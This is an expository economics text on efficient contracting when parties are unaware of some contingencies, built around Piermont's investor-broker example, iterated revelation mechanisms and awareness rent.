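Both yardsticks compare outcomes as though the types were already public. While types are private, each party chooses its report by comparing the outcomes that different reports would produce, so changing the outcome for one type can change what another type reports. Economists therefore also ask whether the whole rule is efficient, given what the parties know when they use it. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguish six versions of this question. Economists can evaluate a rule *ex ante*, before anyone knows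 their own type, at the *interim* stage, when each party knows only their own type, or *ex post*, when everyone knows all the types. At each stage, they can compare the rule either with all other rules or only with those that are incentive compatible. An incentive-compatible rule is *incentive efficient* at a given stage if no other incentive-compatible rule Pareto-dominates it.

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, illustrates the difference with a sale. The seller values an object at 0 or 80, and the buyer values it at 100 or 20. Each knows only their own value and considers the other's two values equally likely. Trade is worthwhile unless the seller's value is 80 and the buyer's is 20. Suppose a mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the answers make trade worthwhile, sets the price halfway between them. This plan isn't incentive compatible,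 because a seller with a value of 0 earns more by claiming a value of 80. An honest answer leads to a sale at 10 or 50, which earns the seller 30 on average. Claiming 80 loses the sale to a buyer with a value of 20 but raises the price to 90 for a buyer with a value of 100, which earns the seller 45 on average.

To keep the parties honest, the mediator has to block some worthwhile trades. Call a seller with a value of 0 or a buyer with a value of 100 *keen*, and the others *reluctant*. Myerson compares plans that always let two keen parties trade, but let a keen and a reluctant party trade only some of the time:

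| Chance of trade when only one party is keen | Expected profit if keen | Expected profit if reluctant | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | 33.33 | 0 | 16.67 |
| 5/8 | 28.13 | 3.13 | 15.63 |
| 1/2 | 25 | 5 | 15 |

The plan with a 5/6 chance misses a worthwhile trade one time in twelve. An observer who knew both values would call every missed trade inefficient, but no incentive-compatible plan misses fewer. The plan is also ex-ante incentive efficient, since no incentive-compatible plan gives both parties a higher expected profit before they learn their types. A party who already knows they are reluctant has less reason to favor it, because it pays them nothing. At the interim stage, a change counts as an improvement only if every possible type gains from it, so all three plans are efficient by that test.

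Myerson judges a rule by what people know when they use it. If their welfare matters as they assess it then, the views of a reluctant seller and a keen one both count, and an average over the two reflects only what was known before the seller learned which they were. The timing of the agreement matters for the same reason. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studied how the efficiency of contracts depends on whether the parties commit to a mechanism before or after they learn their private information. Holmstrom and Myerson found that the parties may unanimously reject a rule even though it is incentive efficient, and they defined *durable* rules as those that withstand proposals to replace them.

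Unawareness makes the two earlier stages hard to use, since both require beliefs about unknown revelations that Piermont doubts people can form. *Common Certainty and Efficiency with Incomplete Information* restates Holmstrom and Myerson's result that checking whether an incentive-compatible rule is efficient requires looking only at events that are common knowledge. But the investor and the broker cannot have common knowledge that distinguishing ω from ν would help them both if the investor has never thought of the distinction. Piermont avoids these difficulties by judging the contract after both types have been revealed.

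He also judges it without incentive constraints, since he compares it with every contract in *e*. Holmstrom and Myerson considered applying incentive constraints ex post as well. Čopič (2017) says in *Robust Efficient Decision Rules* that they dropped the idea because nobody has anything left to hide once all the information is public. Čopič disagrees, arguing that a rule under which people would lie is not a real alternative at any stage. He calls a rule *robust efficient* if no other feasible rule is at least as good for everyone at all types and better for someone at some types.

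The investor secures the contract worth (5, 1) by threatening to buy α if the broker reveals nothing. When the broker really has nothing to reveal, the result is (2, 0), although both would prefer β, which is worth (3, 2). The rule therefore fails Piermont's test. It is still robust efficient if incentive compatibility is the only constraint. No other contract is as good for both parties as the one worth (5, 1), so an improved rule would have to keep that contract and replace α with β. But the broker would then get 2 by staying silent and only 1 by speaking, and so would reveal nothing.

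Piermont's test is the more demanding one here, and no incentive-compatible plan could pass an equivalent test in Myerson's sale. But Piermont proves that some incentive-compatible mechanism always passes when the expert can express everything the decision maker can. In that setting, there is little reason to accept the waste that incentive efficiency would allow.

### What the decision maker could get alone

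A Pareto-optimal mechanism might still leave the investor worse off than with no mechanism at all. Always buying γ, for instance, pays the investor 1, while choosing β alone pays 3. Piermont therefore adds *individual rationality*, which requires that, for every pair of types,

*V*(*M*(*d*, *e*)) ≥ *V*(*c*) for every *c* in *d*.

The comparison uses the contracts the decision maker can write before the expert speaks. After hearing the broker's explanation, the investor could pick a contract worth 5, but individual rationality guarantees the investor only 3. If it guaranteed 5, the mechanism would have to choose the contract worth (5, 1) after full revelation, and the broker would reveal nothing.

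The expert has no such condition because, as Piermont puts it, "she can take no action on her own". A broker who says nothing cannot prevent the investor from buying an asset, and receives the commission on whatever the investor buys. In Myerson's sale, by contrast, either party can walk away, so the mediator's plan has to leave both willing to take part.

The other conditions protect the expert indirectly. If the broker has nothing to reveal, the investor can get 3 only from β, so individual rationality forces the mechanism to choose β, which pays the broker 2. Incentive compatibility then guarantees at least 2 to a broker who does have something to reveal, since that broker could have kept quiet. This rules out (5, 1), and individual rationality rules out (1, 4), so the contract worth (4, 3) is the only Pareto-optimal one left. (A real broker might refuse to deal with the investor at all,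 and one with a better offer elsewhere would need a guarantee of their own.)

When a mechanism involves several agents and payments, each agent may need a reason to join. Pram and Schipper show that if no outcome has a negative value for anyone, one of their mechanisms leaves no agent worse off for taking part. This guarantee covers only outcomes that the agent could foresee at the start. If another agent raises a new contingency, the rest may have to help pay that agent's reward, so someone who suspects that they are overlooking something might prefer to stay out. In Pram and Schipper's procurement auction, the buyer pays the reward, so the sellers do not face this risk.

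## From the two properties to efficiency as an omniscient designer sees it

Piermont argues that a Pareto-optimal mechanism makes efficient use of whatever the parties reveal, so if it is also incentive compatible, an omniscient designer would call the contract efficient. This inference is correct in his model, but it relies on several of the model's assumptions, some of which fail in ordinary deals.

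### The argument in two steps

Let *d* and *e* be the true types of the decision maker and the expert, and let *d′* and *e′* be their reported types. The mechanism can depend only on the reports.

- By Pareto optimality, no contract in *e′* dominates *M*(*d′*, *e′*).
- By incentive compatibility, neither party gains by reporting less than it knows, so *d′* = *d* and *e′* = *e*.

It follows that no contract in *e* dominates the realised contract, *M*(*d*, *e*). Since the expert can express everything the decision maker can, *e* contains every contract that the two could express between them. The omniscient designer considers exactly these contracts, and so finds none that would have been better for both.

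The person who runs the mechanism can verify the Pareto step by comparing the contract with everything else in *e′*, but not that *e′* is complete, because nobody can prove that they have nothing more to name. She can believe it is complete only because the expert had no incentive to withhold anything.

Efficiency depends only on the expert's honesty. If the decision maker hides something, the expert still does best to reveal everything, and the mechanism still picks a contract that nothing in *e* dominates. Under one of the rules discussed earlier, an investor who pretended never to have heard of β moved the contract from (4, 3) to (5, 1). The broker lost 2, but the new contract was still efficient. The expert's inequality therefore affects whether there are gains to divide, and the decision maker's affects how the parties divide them.

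(The two properties are sufficient but not necessary. If an expert hides a distinction between two states in which every action has the same payoffs, the contract is no worse for it.)

### Three rules for the investor and the broker

The example of the investor and the broker shows why the argument needs both steps. The broker either knows no more than the investor, who can write only the three constant contracts, or can also distinguish ω from ν. Here are three rules, with the payoffs they give the investor and the broker:

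| Rule | Broker reveals nothing | Broker reveals the distinction | Result when the broker knows the distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investor's favourite among the revealed contracts | (3, 2) | (5, 1) | The broker keeps quiet: (3, 2) |
| Always β | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) either way |
| β after silence; γ in ω and β in ν after revelation | (3, 2) | (4, 3) | The broker speaks: (4, 3) |

The rule that picks the investor's favourite contract is Pareto optimal for every report. None of the three constant contracts dominates β, and none of the nine contracts dominates the one worth (5, 1). But the broker would rather get 2 than 1 and so keeps quiet, which means the rule optimises for a false report. The second-price auction described by Pram and Schipper has the same fault, because it optimises for a value that one bidder reported without knowing of the relevant contingency.

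The rule of always buying β has the opposite fault. It gives the broker no reason to hide anything, but the investor makes no use of what the broker reveals.

Both rules end in the same contract, which an omniscient designer would call inefficient because (4, 3) would have been better for everyone. The remedies differ because the investor has too much freedom after the revelation under the first rule and too little under the second. Someone who saw only the finished contract could not tell which problem had produced it.

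The last rule has both properties. The broker gains 1 by speaking, and none of the nine contracts dominates the one that results.

### An expert who doesn't mind either way

Incentive compatibility ensures that nobody gains by hiding a contingency, but the argument requires the slightly stronger condition that nobody hides one. An expert who is indifferent between revealing a contingency and hiding it might hide it, and strong incentive compatibility rules out the cases where this would change the contract.

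Even without it, Pareto optimality determines who bears the loss. Suppose the expert hides something out of indifference, and the parties end up with *M*(*d*, *e′*) instead of *M*(*d*, *e*). Both contracts are worth the same to her. *M*(*d*, *e′*) cannot be worth more to the decision maker, because it would then dominate *M*(*d*, *e*), and both belong to *e*. So any loss falls entirely on the decision maker, and the expert could have prevented it without being worse off.

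Economists usually assume that indifferent people in such cases do what the designer hopes. That seems fair when they lose nothing by speaking and the two parties are on decent terms. Without the assumption, we can conclude only that an efficient outcome is among those that could reasonably occur.

### What two people can express together

So far the expert has been able to express everything the decision maker can, so "between them" needed no definition. When each party knows of something the other does not, the phrase has two possible meanings.

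Suppose a farmer distinguishes wet summers from dry ones, an insurer distinguishes hot summers from cold ones, and a policy can either pay or not pay. Each can write four contracts. Both can write "always pay" and "never pay", so there are six different contracts in all. But once they have explained their distinctions to each other, they can tell four kinds of summer apart and write sixteen contracts. One of the ten new contracts pays only in hot, dry summers, and it may well be the policy they want.

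Whether a contract is efficient can depend on the list of contracts it is compared with. Suppose one party distinguishes ω from ν but has never heard of γ, and the other knows all three assets but does not distinguish the states. With the payoffs of the investor and the broker, none of the five different contracts on their two lists dominates constant β. But if the parties combine what they know, they can write "γ in ω, β in ν", which neither could write alone and which is better for both than constant β.

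An omniscient designer has to use the longer list. She knows of the two states from one party and of γ from the other, and it would be strange if she could not put them together. Pram and Schipper define their standard in this way. They represent levels of awareness by a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two levels have a least level that includes both, and they require the outcome to be efficient at the level that combines all the agents' reports. Piermont notes that with unranked types it is not obvious which contracts become feasible, and he leaves the matter open. (He also shows that with such types, no mechanism may have both properties.)

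Even the longer list may be too short, because people who pool their ideas sometimes think of something that neither had thought of before. In these models, pooling only combines what the parties already knew, though Pram and Schipper let the planner add any relevant awareness of her own when she reports back to the agents.

### When an explanation changes the value of old contracts

Piermont's argument also assumes that a contract is worth the same before and after the expert speaks. Piermont secured this in the 2023 version with the two consistency conditions on finer descriptions. In symbols, suppose a state *w* with probability *p*(*w*) turns out to consist of several finer states *w′* with probabilities *p′*(*w′*), and let *v* and *v′* be a party's payoffs under the coarser and the finer description. Then, for every action *a*,

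Σ *p′*(*w′*) = *p*(*w*) and Σ *p′*(*w′*) *v′*(*w′*, *a*) = *p*(*w*) *v*(*w*, *a*),

where the sums run over the finer states that make up *w*. Any contract that the decision maker could already write calls for a single action throughout *w*. By the second condition, *w* therefore contributes as much to the contract's expected payoff as it did before. Constant β, for example, is still worth 3 to the investor after the broker has spoken.

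The condition on probabilities is an instance of *reverse Bayesianism*, a rule that Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed for people whose awareness grows. In ordinary Bayesian learning, a person rules out some states and shifts their probability to the remaining ones in proportion. Karni and Vierø run the process backwards. When new states appear, the person takes probability for them from the old states in proportion, so the old states keep their relative likelihoods. If π₀ and π₁ are the person's probabilities before and after the discovery, then for any two old events *E* and *F* that the person considered possible,

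π₁(*E*) / π₁(*F*) = π₀(*E*) / π₀(*F*).

The rule covers two kinds of discovery. Karni and Vierø define a state as a complete list of the consequences that each available act would have, so two acts and two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, adding five new states to the old four. Columbus made this kind of discovery, since he could not have listed an unknown continent among the possible results of his voyage. Discovering a third act instead raises the number to 2³ = 8, splitting each old state in two. One of their examples is the invention of option trading, which gave investors new ways to reach familiar gains and losses.

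If old states only split, they still cover everything that can happen, so fixed ratios between their probabilities imply fixed probabilities. But if new states are added, the values of old contracts can change even though the ratios stay the same. Suppose the investor and the broker both distinguish ω from ν and then learn that the market might close. They give a closure a probability of 0.2, which leaves 0.4 each for ω and ν. If a closure makes β worthless to the investor and α worth 5, then β falls in value from 3 to 2.4 and α rises from 2 to 2.6. The investor now prefers α, although reverse Bayesianism holds. Karni and Vierø's theory allows for this, because it keeps the ranking of two acts fixed only if they have the same consequences in the new states. Valenzuela-Stookey, Vierø and a co-author (2020) extended the theory to discoveries that rule out states the person had considered possible.

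Splitting states can also change the ratios. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe someone wondering whether the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy tonight, and whether it is in French or German. The person then realizes that the language might be easy or difficult. The owner has simple tastes and probably chooses films with easy language, and easy language suggests a thriller. For illustration, suppose the two genres seemed equally likely at first. If easy language has a probability of 0.8, and thrillers make up three quarters of easy films and one quarter of difficult ones, the probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, even though the person has received no new information about tonight's film.

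Something similar could happen to the investor. Suppose that, once the broker has explained exchange rates, the investor realises that ω has a probability of 0.8, as the broker knew all along. The investor's old averages of 2 for α, 3 for β and 1 for γ were simply wrong. Four of the nine contracts are now worth the following:

| Contract | Investor | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| α in both | 3.2 | 0 |
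| β in both | 1.2 | 2 |
| α in ω, γ in ν | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| γ in ω, β in ν | 2.8 | 3.6 |

The two-step argument still holds after the change. An omniscient designer would judge the contract by its value once everything is revealed. By that measure, none of the nine contracts dominates "γ in ω, β in ν", and the broker still prefers it to the 2 that would result from silence.

The parties lose individual rationality. The investor's best constant contract is now α, worth 3.2, and only contracts that buy α in ω are worth at least that much to the investor. These give the broker at most 0.8. If the broker really has nothing to reveal, the investor values β at 3 and is entitled to it, so a silent broker gets 2. A broker who knows the distinction will therefore say nothing, and no rule can be incentive compatible, Pareto optimal and individually rational at once. The contract worth (2.8, 3.6) would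 work if the investor were promised less, for instance a contract at least as good as β at its corrected value of 1.2. But the investor would have to accept in advance that an explanation might show the contract they had been planning to sign to be worth less than they thought.

One defence of reverse Bayesianism treats such cases as a growth in awareness followed by ordinary learning. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) separates the two formally by first extending the person's beliefs to the larger set of possibilities and then conditioning on what the person has learned. The old ratios are certain to survive only if the conditioning step changes nothing. In response to counterexamples by Mahtani, Roussos (2024) makes a different division in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, where a theory must describe how a person's set of possibilities changes before it can say how beliefs should extend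 to the new set. Steele and Stefánsson reject a separate learning stage as artificial because nothing in the cinema example seems to prompt it.

Piermont argues that a revelation gives the decision maker no reason to change any probabilities, because it concerns how to describe the states and not which of them will occur. That is true of the content of the broker's explanation, but in a negotiation the investor also learns that a broker on commission chose to give it. Whether this choice is informative depends on the rule. If the broker gets the contract "γ in ω, β in ν" for speaking and constant β for silence, speaking pays 2 more in ω and the same in ν. The broker would therefore speak however likely ω was, so the investor can infer nothing about the probabilities from the fact that the broker spoke.

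### Whose probabilities?

In Piermont's model, both parties use the same probability for each state. However, being aware of a state does not tell anyone how likely it is, so two people can be aware of the same states and still disagree about their probabilities.

Suppose the investor gives ω a probability of 0.8 and the broker gives it 0.2. Each values contracts by their own lights:

| Contract | Value to the investor | Value to the broker |
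|---|---|---|
| γ in ω, β in ν | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| α in ω, γ in ν | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Both parties now want to exchange the first contract for the second, so the first is inefficient by the ordinary Pareto test, applied to what each party believes. Yet the investor gains from the exchange only if the probability of ω is above ¾, and the broker gains only if it is below ⅓. They are in effect betting against each other because they disagree about how likely ω is.

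Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. He objects that the Pareto principle treats it like agreement between people who also share their reasons. *Philippe Mongin*, a memorial article, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. An outsider who knows they cannot both win has little reason to count their agreement in the war's favour.

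Suppose a consistent evaluator adds the two payoffs together. Buying α in ω and γ in ν yields a total of 4 in either state, while buying γ in ω and β in ν yields 6 or 8, depending on the state. This evaluator would reject the exchange whatever the probability of ω, although both parties want it. The memorial article also credits Mongin with impossibility theorems from 1995 on combining the preferences of people whose beliefs differ.

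Several economists have proposed Pareto criteria that discount bets of this kind. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) adds a condition to the usual criterion. For one contract to dominate another, the parties must prefer it given their own beliefs, and there must also be a single probability at which all of them would gain. They need not hold that probability, and nobody has to know the true one. The exchange above fails the condition because no probability is both above ¾ and below ⅓. An omniscient designer who used this criterion would not object to "γ in ω, β in ν".

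She would still object to constant β. Replacing β with γ in ω gives both parties 2 more in that state and changes nothing in ν, so both gain under any belief that gives ω positive probability. The example's main verdict therefore does not depend on shared beliefs, and it would hold under a much stricter criterion than the one Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose.

One reasonable objection is that an evaluator who discounts the agreement between the investor and the broker substitutes her judgement for theirs, even though each may have heard the other's opinion and remained unconvinced. There is also a practical difficulty, because if the parties are free to change the contract by mutual consent, they will make the exchange whatever the omniscient designer thinks of it.

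Parties who agree about the probabilities may both be wrong, but some contracts are efficient anyway. The contracts worth (5, 1), (4, 3) and (1, 4) remain efficient at any shared probability that gives each state some chance, because for each of them a single weighting of the two parties' payoffs supports its choice of asset in both states. But parties who wrongly gave ω a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5 could sign "α in ω, γ in ν", which is wasteful at 0.5 even though none of the nine contracts dominates it at 0.2. Knowing every contingency the parties know of would not help anyone see this waste.

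### How much an omniscient designer knows

Suppose there is also a fourth asset, δ, which would pay the investor 5 and the broker 5 in either state. None of the nine original contracts pays the investor more than 5 or the broker more than 4, so buying δ dominates all of them, including the one worth (4, 3). If neither party has heard of δ, the omniscient designer hasn't either, and she calls the contract worth (4, 3) efficient. If the broker has heard of δ, the designer calls the same contract wasteful, even though the assets and payoffs are the same in both cases.

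Pram and Schipper's model has the same limit. Each agent has a true type at the highest level of awareness but perceives only the part that concerns what the agent is aware of. Even the agents' pooled awareness may fall short of that level. If the rival, who asked 67 for *b* and *c*, adds 20 for *a*, the contractor who needs 80 for all three items wins, at 80 against 87. But if an item *d* that nobody has thought of will cost the winner 30 and the rival 10, the true totals are 110 and 97, and the rival should have got the job. The outcome still meets the standard, which requires efficiency only at the two contractors' pooled level of awareness.

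It is hard to see what else this standard could require. No mechanism can extract an idea that nobody has, and almost every contract ever written would fail a standard that counted every undiscovered possibility. But "omniscient" is a misleading word for a designer who may know no more than the parties do, and the standard is easier to meet the less the parties know.

For the same reason, the standard ignores whether anyone has an incentive to learn. Suppose the broker starts out ignorant of the distinction and could learn it by taking a course that costs the equivalent of 1.5. Under the rule that pays 3 for revealing it and 2 for silence, the course isn't worth taking, so the broker stays ignorant and the investor buys β. The omniscient designer judges this outcome efficient because she doesn't know the distinction either.

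### Shares of the gain, and a designer who knows very little

The omniscient designer would approve of (5, 1), (4, 3) and (1, 4) alike. The rule of always buying γ has both properties even though it ignores everything the broker reveals. Only individual rationality excludes that rule, and an investor should care about individual rationality at least as much as about efficiency.

A designer can meet the omniscient designer's standard of efficiency while knowing far less. The designer can use Piermont's mechanism that lets the expert choose among the revealed contracts, provided the decision maker does at least as well as choosing alone, and add a clause that settles any tie in the decision maker's favour. These instructions don't refer to states or assets, so even a designer who is unaware of exchange rates can issue them. For the investor and the broker, they reproduce the only one of the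 three rules that had both properties.

No revealed contract can dominate the expert's choice under this instruction. A dominating contract would also leave the decision maker well enough off to qualify, so either the expert or the tie-breaking clause would have selected it. The designer must know what each contract is worth to the decision maker once somebody has named it, since otherwise the decision maker could overstate what he would get alone. Piermont assumes that she knows this. In Pram and Schipper's model, the planner has to elicit the agents' values as well as their awareness, and she uses payments to do so.

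## Building the contract round by round as contingencies are revealed

The investor cannot promise the broker a reward that depends on ω and ν before the broker has explained them. A decision maker may still have a private plan. In Piermont's illustration, he intends to propose a contract with certain payoffs if the expert reveals it. But the expert cannot hold him to a private intention.

In Piermont's solution, the decision maker commits only to contracts he can already describe. He signs one of them, and it stays in force until the expert agrees to replace it. This promise doesn't refer to anything unrevealed, so he can make it before he knows what the expert will say.

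### The standing contract

The procedure is called an *iterated revelation mechanism*, and it runs as follows:

1. The decision maker states which contracts he can express and proposes one of them. This becomes the standing contract.
2. The expert reveals new contingencies or actions, or adds nothing. If she adds nothing, the process ends and the standing contract takes effect.
3. If she has added something, the decision maker makes a new proposal, using anything revealed so far. He may simply propose the standing contract again.
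4. The expert accepts or rejects the proposal. If she accepts, it becomes the standing contract and the parties return to step 2. If she rejects it, the process ends and the old standing contract takes effect.

Suppose the investor starts by proposing β, worth 3 to the investor and 2 to the broker. The broker explains the difference between ω and ν. The investor would now like to buy α in ω and β in ν, which pays (5, 1), but the broker would reject that and keep the 2 from β. The best contract for the investor that the broker will accept is γ in ω and β in ν, worth (4, 3). The broker accepts it and has nothing to add, so it takes effect.

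The right to refuse protects the expert from a worse contract, but any gain depends on what the decision maker proposes next, which she has to predict. Piermont therefore interprets the plan of proposals both as the decision maker's own understanding of what he will do and as the expert's belief about it.

### Which outcomes the procedure can reach

With the decision maker's type fixed at *t*₀, let *f* be a rule that assigns a contract *f*(*t*) to each type *t* of expert. Piermont's first theorem is that some iterated revelation mechanism produces *f* exactly when *f* is monotone.

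Rejecting a proposal has the same result as having stopped one round earlier, so in the proof we can describe anything the expert might do by the sequence of types she reveals, *t*₀ ⊂ *t*₁ ⊂ … ⊂ *tₙ*, where *tₙ* is contained in her true type. She ends up with the contract the decision maker proposed after the last revelation.

- Any rule that a mechanism of this kind produces is monotone, because a more expressive expert can make every sequence of revelations that a less expressive one can.
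- Now suppose *f* is monotone. Let the decision maker answer any sequence that ends in *tₙ* by proposing *f*(*tₙ*), which he can describe by then. An expert of type *t* who reveals everything at once gets *W*(*f*(*t*)). Any other sequence ends in some *tₙ* ⊆ *t* and gives her *W*(*f*(*tₙ*)), which by monotonicity is no more. So full revelation is a best response, and it leads to *f*(*t*).

Every procedure that relies on voluntary disclosure produces a monotone rule, so this one can reach any outcome that the others can. If the rule *f* is strongly monotone, meaning that the expert's payoff rises strictly whenever revealing more changes the contract, another theorem by Piermont shows that some iterated revelation mechanism has *f* as its only outcome.

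The second half of the proof needs only one round of revelation. An expert who trusted the decision maker to follow *f* could tell him everything immediately. The rounds matter when the decision maker chooses each proposal to suit himself, as he naturally would if he had never announced *f*.

A decision maker who can keep his commitments loses nothing by aiming for full revelation. If the expert would stop revealing contingencies at a certain contract under some plan, he can offer her that same contract if she reveals the rest, and both parties get the same payoffs as before (Piermont 2023).

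Piermont also reads the first theorem as an impossibility result. If the decision maker cannot commit to letting the expert refuse a replacement, no mechanism guarantees full revelation. A politician who drafts a law in several stages, for example, could hardly give a scientific adviser a credible veto over each new draft. But an expert whose interests coincide with the decision maker's, such as a broker paid a fixed share of the investor's profits, will speak even without a veto.

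When interests conflict, the party aware of more contingencies may reveal none of them. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who has not conceived of all the costs a supplier might have. The supplier can mention other possible costs before the buyer offers a menu of contracts, and the buyer has not committed in advance to how it will respond. If the buyer has overlooked only lower costs, no type of supplier mentions them.

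### Proposing as if nothing more will come

There are as many of these mechanisms as monotone rules, so the decision maker still has to choose what to propose. Proposing the contract he likes best now works well for him if the expert has nothing more to reveal, but if he proposes one that gives the expert little, she will later accept more of the contracts he prefers.

Starting with α, which pays the broker nothing, is a gamble of this kind. Compared with starting with β, it gets the investor 5 instead of 4 if the broker knows the distinction between ω and ν, but 2 instead of 3 if the broker has nothing to reveal. If the broker knows the distinction with probability *p*, the investor's expected payoff is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p* from starting with α and 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p* from starting with β. Starting with α is better on average if *p* is above ½.

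An investor who has never thought about exchange rates cannot do this calculation, because it requires the probability of a revelation the investor cannot describe and the payoffs 5 and 4, which depend on what the broker would say. Piermont therefore considers a cautious decision maker who judges plans by their worst case. A plan is *robust* if, after any revelations that could occur under it, the worst result of continuing with it is at least as good as the worst result of switching to any other plan. The worst case covers every type of expert who could have made the revelations so far.

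Piermont proves that robust plans lead to the same outcomes as *myopic* ones. A myopic decision maker begins with his favourite among the contracts he can express. After each revelation, he proposes the contract *c* in *tₙ* that maximises

*V*(*c*) subject to *W*(*c*) ≥ *W*(standing contract).

In other words, he takes the best contract the expert will accept and ignores how it will limit his later proposals.

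The myopic proposal is the cautious choice because no other plan has a better worst case. He can always propose the standing contract again, so his payoff never falls from one round to the next, and the worst case is that the expert has nothing more to reveal. Her type is then exactly *tₙ*, so any plan must end in a contract in *tₙ* that is no worse for her than the standing contract, since she will refuse anything worse. The myopic proposal is the best of these contracts for him.

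The same reasoning shows why, under a robust plan, the decision maker never proposes a contract he likes less than the myopic one. The expert may have no more contingencies to reveal, in which case the decision maker could have guaranteed himself more by proposing the myopic contract and repeating it in every later round.

The comparison also depends on how the expert would react if he departed from his plan. Piermont assumes that she would respond as well as she could, given what she had already revealed. Dropping this assumption would only add to the possible bad outcomes of a departure, so myopic plans would still be robust.

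A myopic decision maker who judges by the worst case can carry out his plan, because he only has to compare contracts that somebody has already described. Judging this way may still seem excessive, since he plans each round as though he won't learn anything, and people usually consult an expert because they expect to.

### Why the expert takes her time

The expert may gain by revealing what she knows in stages. Piermont demonstrated this in 2023 with an example that has three equally likely states and four actions, here labelled P, Q, R and S. Each pair gives the decision maker's payoff first:

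| State | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (3, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (4, 1) | (3, 3) |

At first only the expert can tell the states apart. The decision maker can write four constant contracts, which are worth 2, 5/3, 4/3 and 1 to him, so he proposes P in every state. The payoffs are (2, 1).

If the expert reveals all three states at once, he proposes P in state 1, Q in state 2 and R in state 3. He gets his favourite action in every state, and the payoffs are (3, 4/3). The expert gains 1/3 and accepts.

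She can do better by explaining only how to tell state 1 from the other two. He must still choose one action for states 2 and 3, and Q is best for him, averaging 2.5. He therefore proposes P in state 1 and Q otherwise, which gives average payoffs of (7/3, 5/3). If the expert could speak only once, she would stop here, because no other disclosure would give her more than 4/3.

That would be wasteful, since using S instead of Q in state 3 would pay (8/3, 2), which is better for both. A second round solves the problem. The expert now explains the difference between states 2 and 3. The decision maker would like to use R in state 3, but that would reduce her payoff from 5/3 to 4/3, and she would reject it. The best contract she will accept uses S in state 3:

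| After the expert has revealed | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | P | P | P | (2, 1) |
| How to recognise state 1 | P | Q | Q | (7/3, 5/3) |
| All three states | P | Q | S | (8/3, 2) |

After the first disclosure, the decision maker promised Q in state 3, which gives the expert a payoff of 2, only because he could not yet distinguish state 3 from state 2. Once Q is in the standing contract, he cannot remove it without offering her something at least as good overall.

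The order in which the expert discloses the states also matters. If she first explained how to recognise state 3, he would respond with P in states 1 and 2 and R in state 3, which pays (8/3, 1). After she explained the rest, he could still get his favourite contract accepted, and she would end up with only 4/3. She would also get 4/3 if she started with state 2. To get the full 2, she therefore has to foresee his proposals. All three routes still end in a Pareto-optimal contract, so a poor choice reduces her gain but not the efficiency of the final contract.

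Piermont calls the expert's extra payoff her *awareness rent*, and attributes it to her control over the flow of awareness. In this example her payoff rises from 1 to 2, so the rent is 1. She would have received 1/3 for revealing everything at once, and the other 2/3 comes from revealing it in the right order. The decision maker ends up with 8/3, which is 2/3 more than he started with and 1/3 less than he would get if he knew all the states and could choose freely. Piermont describes the rent as the implicit cost of incomplete contracts. The decision maker can eventually write a complete contract, but he has to share the benefit with the expert.

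He can't avoid paying by insisting that the expert tell him everything at once, because he can't check whether she has, and with only one round she would stop at (7/3, 5/3). The second round is worth 1/3 to each of them. The process must eventually end because Piermont assumes that each type has only finitely many less expressive types.

Building the contract in rounds also keeps a decision maker from gaining by feigning ignorance. Pretending never to have heard of β helped the investor when the broker had to reveal everything at once, but it doesn't help when the broker can speak more than once. The investor starts with α, worth (2, 0). The broker mentions β, and the investor switches to it, which raises the payoffs to (3, 2). The broker then explains the exchange rate, and the investor has to offer the contract worth (4, 3), just as an honest investor would.

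### What any efficient mechanism must give each party

A designer might want a mechanism that is individually rational, incentive compatible and Pareto optimal. She needs honest reports from both sides, so she can begin by asking the decision maker for his type and then run an iterated revelation mechanism that depends on his answer. Piermont proves that this approach covers every possibility. A mechanism has the three properties exactly when it is equivalent to a family of iterated revelation mechanisms, one for each report, that satisfies these conditions:

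- Each contract the parties reach is Pareto optimal among the revealed contracts that the expert would accept in place of the previous one.
- For the same final revelation by the expert, the decision maker never ends up worse off for having reported more.
- The decision maker always gets at least what he could get alone.

The expert's honesty doesn't need a separate condition, because her right to refuse already ensures it. The first condition is as strong as ordinary Pareto optimality, even though it considers only contracts the expert would accept. Any contract that dominates the current one pays her at least as much, so she would accept it.

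This result reduces the search for efficient mechanisms to a search among plans for making proposals. Piermont uses it to find the two extremes.

In the mechanism that is best for the decision maker, he reports his type and then proposes myopically, with any tie settled in the expert's favour. This mechanism has all three properties and, for every pair of types, gives him at least as much as any other mechanism that has them. It therefore gives the expert the least. If another such mechanism gave her less, it would give him no more, so the myopic contract would Pareto dominate it.

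The three-state example shows why the decision maker cannot get more. An expert may recognise state 1 but be unable to tell states 2 and 3 apart. Among the contracts she can express, only one is Pareto optimal and gives the decision maker at least the 2 he could get alone. It uses P in state 1 and Q otherwise, and pays her 5/3. Any mechanism with the three properties must therefore pay this expert 5/3. An expert who knows all three states can imitate her, so she must get at least 5/3 as well. The contract worth (3, 4/3) is Pareto optimal, but no such mechanism can deliver it because it would pay the fully informed expert only 4/3.

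Piermont proves the general case by applying this reasoning to one type after another, starting with the least expressive. Suppose no efficient mechanism gives the decision maker more than the myopic one when he faces less expressive experts. By Pareto optimality, no efficient mechanism gives those experts less either. A more expressive expert can imitate any of them, so she must get at least as much as the myopic procedure had already guaranteed her. Given that minimum, the myopic proposal is the best the decision maker can do.

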